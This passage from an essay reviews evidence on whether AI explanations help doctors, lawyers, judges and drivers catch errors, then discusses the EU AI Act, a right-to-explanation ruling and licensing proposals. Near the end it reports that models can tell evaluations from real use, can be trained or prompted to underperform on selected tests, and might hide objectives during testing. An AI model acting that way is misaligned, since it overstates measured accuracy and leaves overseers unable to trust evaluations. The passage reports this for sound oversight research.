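| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, heat maps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. Their conclusion is a little too strong, because the interval includes a benefit that would restore more than half of the lost accuracy. Still, a hospital could not rely on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model.

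Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. This was a clue to the error, but to use it, a clinician had to do most of an auditor's work during a single diagnosis. They had to notice that the map was bright over bone, realise that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the prediction depended on age.

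### Boxes and comparison images

Different kinds of explanation can affect doctors differently. In 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was correct for six and wrong for two. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see either local explanations, which put a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly supported the diagnosis, or global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison. Radiologists prepared both kinds to resemble the output of a good system.

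| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with comparison images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |

Boxes raised overall accuracy from about 71% to 76%, and the whole gain came from cases where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, physicians in both groups diagnosed correctly only about a quarter of the time, and the small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

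Physicians also spent less time on the advice when it came with a box, and they were quicker to align with it whether it was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as reliance without verification. A box might instead make a diagnosis quicker to verify, but then physicians should have rejected more of the wrong advice, and they did not.

The experiment cannot show whether either explanation was better than none, because every physician saw AI advice with an explanation. It also does not show how many of the wrong diagnoses the advice caused. For example, when the advice incorrectly labeled a rib fracture as a lung nodule, physicians found the fracture in only 8 of 58 readings. But they gave the right diagnosis in only 87 of 161 readings with correct advice, so the case was hard even without misleading advice.

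The type of explanation had no clear effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they felt, so an auditor who relied on a questionnaire would have missed the difference in accuracy.

### Written reasons and average gains

Language models can give a doctor reasons for a diagnosis instead of a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan.

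| GPT-4 output | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' change from working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons | 13 of 20 (first choice) | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was right or wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 19.2 points. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the plain diagnosis. This gives little support to the study's conclusion that such reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors.

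Part of the gain may have come from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for correctness. It had no significant advantage when they kept only the patients for whom all three formats were equally right or wrong, though this excluded cases where the AI may have mattered most. The study provides little evidence on error detection because GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was wrong about only four patients.

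Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, although doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Seeing the alternatives did not stop radiologists from following a wrong first choice. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so some of the difference in radiologists' results may be due to which patients it misdiagnosed.

Other medical trials have had mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed 13 studies of performance and found that explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with AI predictions and 88.5% accurate when a saliency map was added, but the last increase was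 not significant.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy patients, from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists detected 90.4% of the diseased cases both with and without explanations, so accuracy on healthy patients must have risen from about 68% to 77%. Fewer false alarms would spare patients unnecessary tests, but the explanations would not help a hospital that bought the system to reduce missed disease.

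### Making an error cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In the experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard enough that using the explanation saved effort. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand, and fell when participants could earn a bonus for correct answers.

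Suppose a fracture detector is wrong about one X-ray in 50, and a doctor would spend up to 100 minutes to prevent one wrong diagnosis. A reliable check is then worth up to two minutes per X-ray. If a full reading takes five minutes, the doctor will skip it and accept the detector's output. An explanation that cuts the check to one minute makes checking worthwhile. But if the detector improves until it is wrong about only one X-ray in 200, a check is worth at most 30 seconds, and the doctor will go back to accepting its output unchecked.

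An explanation therefore has to make checking the system's answer less work than redoing the task, and the check has to be able to expose an error. A box around a supposed fracture can do both, because the doctor can look at the bone inside it. A heat map for "no fracture" doesn't save the doctor any work, because a fracture could be anywhere and the doctor still has to read the whole X-ray. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found a similar limit in cancer staging, where explanations of individual lesions let radiologists verify each lesion but not the logic the system used to combine them into a stage.

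Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* reports that this can reduce overreliance, whereas richer explanations can increase it even when they are wrong. But delaying the advice is not always enough. In the experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people could choose whether to see the AI's advice. Those who asked for it followed it more often than people who saw it automatically, whether it was right or wrong. People who did not ask made fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong and more when it was right, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

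### Lawyers and judges

Looking up a citation usually takes much less work than researching the question again, but lawyers do not always do it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. The count does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI, but it shows that an easy check offers no protection when the person responsible skips it. The check is also harder for people without a subscription to a legal database.

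Software can do some of this checking. In tests on excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors when it could search for sources. Its F1 score of 55.0%, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. A lawyer would have to investigate many false alarms and might start to ignore the warnings.

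AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) describes an experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues in which law students completed six legal tasks with a retrieval-based tool, with a reasoning model or without AI. Work done with the retrieval tool contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while the reasoning model introduced new ones. The retrieval tool's sources may have helped students catch errors, or the tool may have made fewer errors to begin with. An auditor could test which by giving all the students the same answers, some with planted errors, and showing the sources to only half of them. In another trial, described in University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, students who began with stronger analyses sometimes produced worse work after they added the AI's revisions, so expertise may not be enough to protect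 against poor AI suggestions.

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, the largest experiment with judges, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with general training, or general training alone. They estimate that a district with median exposure to the assistant and its targeted training resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, which is reassuring about quality, but the experiment did not measure whether explanations help judges catch errors. Fewer appeals do not show that judges caught the assistant's mistakes, because a party must notice a fault and be able to pursue it before appealing. The targeted training also moved judges away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to verify, and towards tasks such as improving text. That shift may prevent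 more errors than explanations would.

Risk scores are harder to test. *Man and machine* (2026) identifies work by Imai, Ben-Michael and their colleagues as the first randomised field trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions. To measure overreliance, an auditor would need to know which scores were wrong, but if a judge detains a defendant because of a high score, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. An auditor can avoid this problem by using simulated case files, planting errors that do not depend on the future, such as a wrong number of earlier arrests, and checking whether judges notice them.

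Public confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants and found that people considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal.

### Safety drivers and remote operators

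A safety driver has seconds to catch an error, so even a short explanation may take too long to read. Studies of explanations in cars often don't measure whether drivers catch errors. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* tracked people's eyes as they watched videos of a car asking the driver to take over, with a display that gave the reason and the action needed. The viewers had seven seconds but no vehicle to control. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) showed people driving videos with wrong explanations, such as a car that said it was braking for a cyclist when the obstacle was a pedestrian, and examined their comfort, satisfaction, confidence and willingness to rely on the car.

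A request to take over also tells the driver that something is wrong. A silent failure, in which the car gives no warning, is a harder test. In *How Can I Trust You?*, 40 drivers each completed three drives of about 15 minutes, and the automation failed near the beginning or end of the last one. An auditor could add explanations to such a design. One group would see only the road, and another would also see what the planner had detected and what it intended to do. In some drives, the planner would fail to detect a pedestrian. The auditor would record whether each driver braked in time and how often drivers took over when the planner was behaving correctly.

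Remote operators need a different test because they may supervise through a video link and give the car instructions instead of steering it. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) evaluated such an interface with 14 people experienced in operating ground vehicles remotely. A usability study can find confusing controls, but an audit would also need scenes in which the car's proposed manoeuvre is unsafe. The auditor should run these scenes with the video delay and workload of an ordinary shift, since an operator who catches every error in a quiet laboratory may miss some when several cars need help at once.

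## Whether explanation should be a condition of deployment

A regulator could bar a system from use unless it comes with an explanation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes some way towards such a rule. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in fields such as credit, employment, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists product safety laws, and an AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product those laws cover. The fracture detector would fall under Annex I as a medical device. Vehicles have their own approval rules, and most of the Act does not apply to them directly.

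### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86* pages give the wording as of 27 July 2026. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous or less accurate. They must also cover the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". This wording probably does not require the maker of a fracture detector without heat maps to add them. A maker who supplies heat maps must describe them correctly, but the article sets no test of their faithfulness.

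Under Article 14, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A hospital could meet that last requirement on paper with an hour of training, so an auditor would still have to test whether its radiologists catch the detector's mistakes.

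Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of an Annex III system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might answer that a loan officer refused the loan because of a low credit score and an irregular income, without describing how the model calculated the score. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 86 for the statement that the Act mandates explainability for high-risk systems, but the right is narrower. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and it excludes critical infrastructure and systems that are high-risk only under Annex I. A patient therefore could not use Article 86 to get an explanation of the fracture detector's output. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article,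 argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an EU law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The EU cited late technical standards and guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. A provider that has sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This could discourage repairs, because a developer who retrains a detector to remove a shortcut might lose the exemption if retraining counts as a significant change.

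It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is uncertain whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

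### A refused phone contract in Vienna

EU data protection law already gives some people a right to an explanation. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

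The agency told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her, and it relied on trade secrecy to withhold further details. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, but according to the Vienna court that later heard the case, the profile behind the refusal indicated the opposite. The explanation CK received therefore could not account for the decision.

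An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed much more: the data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor in her case, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that information.

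The Court of Justice required the agency to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not make a general rule excluding trade secrets from access.

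The words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the legal duty, so a reason that merely sounds sensible would breach it. But CK cannot tell from a short explanation whether it is faithful, and the ruling does not guarantee her the material she would need to check. An authority or an auditor has to check instead, for example by making the stated change to her data and rerunning the scoring software.

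### What a person needs and what an auditor needs

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people and accurately tells each of them a change that would have led to acceptance. Many learn that they would have been accepted at a different address. They can correct a wrong address or object to its use, but they can't tell from their own explanations that the model refuses reliable payers from one district three times as often as those from another. An auditor needs data on many applicants and a record of who later paid to discover that.

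The auditor's results would be of little use to an individual. A regulator might accept a model that wrongly refuses 2% of reliable payers, but someone among that 2% still needs to know what went wrong in her own case. A deployer can meet its duty to her with a short statement about that one decision, after the system is in use. The auditor needs test results before deployment, and they may be as long and technical as the claim requires. A law that accepts one document for both purposes will probably fail either the individual or the auditor.

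### Requiring models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, who led the attempt to reconstruct the COMPAS formula, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models designed to be readable. According to Orgad and colleagues, she wants researchers to abandon explanations produced after training. Her approach would spare auditors from having to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

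The argument for requiring explanation is strongest in criminal justice. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Dressel and Farid in which COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than a two-feature model or the combined judgments of lay people. A court that uses a secret formula takes away the defendant's chance to check it, and in this case gains no accuracy in return.

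For images and language, a readable model may be much less accurate. Suppose an opaque fracture detector misses 5 of every 100 fractures, and the best readable one, which uses measured angles and bone densities, misses 12. Banning opaque models would then mean seven more missed fractures per hundred, and easier auditing would hardly justify that to the patients. But developers often benefit from assuming such a gap, so a regulator could require them to build a readable model and report how much accuracy it loses. Where the loss is negligible, as it seems to be for COMPAS, the case for Rudin's rule is strong.

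A readable model can still be invalid, as the asthma term in the pneumonia model showed. After the Vienna case, handing over a long formula, even a readable one, may satisfy an auditor but not the person it scored.

### Requiring validation instead

For medicine, however, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam in 2021 preferred rigorous validation to explanations that software produces after the fact for individual predictions. The hip fracture audit that Oakden-Rayner led supports their position. No heat map could have shown that the detector missed a quarter of the fractures at a second hospital, which the audit found by running it there.

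Validation covers only the conditions someone thought to include, so it can miss a shortcut that works at every hospital tested. Explanations are also a good source of hypotheses about why a detector fails, as the COVID-19 study showed. These are reasons to use explanations during an audit, but they do not show that a hospital should reject a well-validated detector because it lacks them.

Language models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. They also cite evidence that developers can train or prompt models to do badly on selected tests. A fracture detector has no comparable ability, but a legal research assistant could check its citations more carefully when a question looks like a test.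 Its measured accuracy would then overstate its accuracy for paying clients. Disguising test questions as ordinary work would help, and evidence from inside the model might too.

### Licensing one use at a time

Konrad and colleagues would authorise a particular use of a system instead of the model in general. They accept that evidence about a model's internal mechanism is relevant to deployment, but they use the term "open-box fallacy" for the demand that such evidence should determine the decision.

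Their first argument is that a model's ability varies sharply between similar tasks, so a general licence would cover tasks beyond its abilities as well as those within them. In a field experiment, management consultants who used AI worked faster and better on many tasks. On one complex task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those who did not.

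They also argue that understanding a model does not ensure control over it, and cite the 53-point gap in the medical triage study. The gap is overstated, but most of the study's corrections failed, which supports the same conclusion.

Konrad and colleagues set six conditions and propose a measure called Verification Coverage to report whether a deployment meets them. Each component $v_i$ scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented for deployment $d$, and 0 if it is not. The weakest component decides the result:

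$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min}(d) = \min_i v_i(d)$$

A single zero on a required component therefore blocks authorisation, however high the other scores are. If every component scores 1, the responsible institution may consider the deployment but does not have to approve it. An evaluator may publish a weighted average, but only alongside the six separate scores.

Suppose a hospital wants to use the fracture detector in its emergency department, with a radiologist reading every X-ray afterwards.

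| Component | What the hospital can show | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Software blocks hips with metal implants, and logs show that 96% of X-rays submitted are within the approved use | 1 |
| Verifier strength | The radiologist's reading, later scans and surgery provide checks on the output | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | Staff can report problems, but nobody measures whether accuracy is falling | 0 |
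| Accountability clarity | The deployment record names the head of radiology as responsible | 1 |
| Contestability | Patients can request reasons and a second reading, and the hospital records response times and results | 1 |
| Revocation readiness | A named manager must switch the detector off within a day if its sensitivity falls below 90% | 1 |

The hospital may not proceed because the lowest score is 0, even though the unweighted average would be 83%. Even twenty faithful heat maps would not change that. The rule gives the right result here, because the switch-off threshold is useless if nobody measures sensitivity.

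To fix the weak component, the hospital could review 100 confirmed fractures every quarter, including those the detector missed, and investigate if the detector missed 10 or more. If the detector's true sensitivity stayed at 95%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 3% of quarters. If sensitivity fell to 85%, the hospital would detect the drop within one quarter about 94% of the time. A smaller hospital would need longer to collect 100 fractures, so a fault would last longer before anyone noticed it.

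### Problems with the weakest-component rule

Konrad and colleagues argue that nobody can game the rule by strengthening the other components, but a deployer could still game it by doing the minimum on all six. They suggest an identifiable responsible party in the deployment record as evidence of accountability, but naming a person does not show that the person has the time or authority to act. Since every score is 0 or 1, the result depends heavily on who decides whether a component is "sufficiently documented". Konrad and colleagues want independent assessors and a record of their disagreements, which would help. They acknowledge that the measure is not a validated universal score.

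The rule might also block almost everything. Konrad and colleagues separately rated the rules and institutions around AI in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each of the six components. All five fields have at least one low rating. Medicine's is for monitoring. A review found that documents for only 62 of 692 AI devices authorised in the United States (9.0%) contained a prospective study for monitoring after release. Autonomous systems rate low on contestability, since a pedestrian has little means of appeal. Criminal justice rates low on four components. These ratings describe whole fields, so a careful hospital can do better than its field, and hospitals may monitor a device even if its documents contain no such study. But if a low rating usually meant a zero for individual deployments, the rule would stop most deployments in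 all five fields.

Refusing to authorise a system that lacks an explanation might be justified for a secret risk score that does no better than a simple formula. It is harder to justify for a detector that finds fractures doctors miss. Under such a rule, refusal counts as the safe choice, and the patients who would have benefited are ignored. A regulator could reduce this harm by allowing a limited trial while the hospital builds the missing explanation component, with a fixed end date to keep the trial from becoming permanent.

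### How far the comparison with surgeons holds

Konrad and colleagues' second main argument is that societies license human experts without understanding their minds. A surgeon needs qualifications, supervised practice and a defined role. If her patients do badly, she can face a lawsuit, discipline or the loss of her licence. Nobody asks for a theory of how her brain reaches each decision. Demanding a full account of an AI model's mechanism would therefore hold the model to a different standard from surgeons.

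Perhaps surgeons are not required to explain their decisions at the level of neurons only because nobody can do it. An auditor with white-box access to a fracture detector can record every activation, repeat a decision exactly and change one input at a time. If that evidence is informative and easy to obtain, the lack of a similar requirement for surgeons is no reason to ignore it.

We can also infer more from a person's examination results than from a model's. A surgeon who can recognise an obvious fracture in one hospital will almost certainly recognise one in another, but the fracture detector could not be trusted to do so without a new threshold. Konrad and colleagues use this unevenness in their first argument, but it weakens the comparison in their second, because a model's good test results support fewer conclusions about nearby cases. Their answer is to license each use separately,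 which makes the test more like the work but cannot remove every difference.

Licensing also works partly through deterrence, because surgeons want to avoid lawsuits and protect their careers. A model can't be deterred this way, so the sanctions have to fall on the people who build and deploy it. A model's mistakes can also spread more widely than a surgeon's. If one surgeon misreads a kind of fracture, her colleagues may still recognise it, but 500 hospitals that use the same detector will all have the same blind spot, and an update can introduce a new one at all of them overnight.

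Konrad and colleagues do not claim that an AI system should be treated as a human expert. Most of these differences call for stricter monitoring and new tests after updates, which their scheme can accommodate. The comparison supports their claim that explanation is not always necessary, but it gives much less support to the idea that the checks used for surgeons would be enough for a machine.

### Requiring evidence that can change a decision

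Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability research by whether its findings lead people to take actions, outside interpretability itself, that they would not otherwise have taken. They ask how precisely a study specifies the action and how well it has tested the benefit. By this standard, a map that highlights a printed label contributes little until someone proposes covering the label and shows that the detector then makes fewer errors. They also want researchers to compare their methods with simpler alternatives, such as changing the prompt, and not only with one another.

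Many interpretability studies are still not actionable enough. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers drew this criticism from at least one reviewer.

A misleading explanation can also change a decision. For example, a hospital might buy a detector because its heat maps look convincing. Orgad and colleagues guard against this by asking for tests of both faithfulness and practical benefit. Their definition also does not easily fit audits that find nothing wrong. If an auditor covers the side marker, finds no effect and lets the hospital proceed as planned, the decision stays the same but the hospital has better grounds for it. Orgad and colleagues count better-calibrated trust as a benefit, and an auditor could include such results by stating beforehand which finding would stop the deployment.

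A developer's claims can help a regulator decide when to demand an explanation. If a developer claims only that a detector finds 95% of fractures at one hospital, a large enough test on that hospital's patients can establish this without an explanation. If the developer claims that the detector relies on anatomy and will therefore work with new equipment, the regulator should require evidence of what the detector relies on, such as the marker test. A developer who does not want to provide this evidence can make a narrower claim and accept a narrower licence.

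The hardest case is the claim that a language model has no objective it would conceal during testing. Orgad and colleagues doubt that black-box tests alone can rule this out, and Konrad and colleagues agree that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct source of evidence. But Orgad and colleagues also say that verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is a largely unsolved problem, even when its weights are public. A regulator who required such proof for deployment today would have to reject every advanced language model or accept evidence that does not prove the claim.
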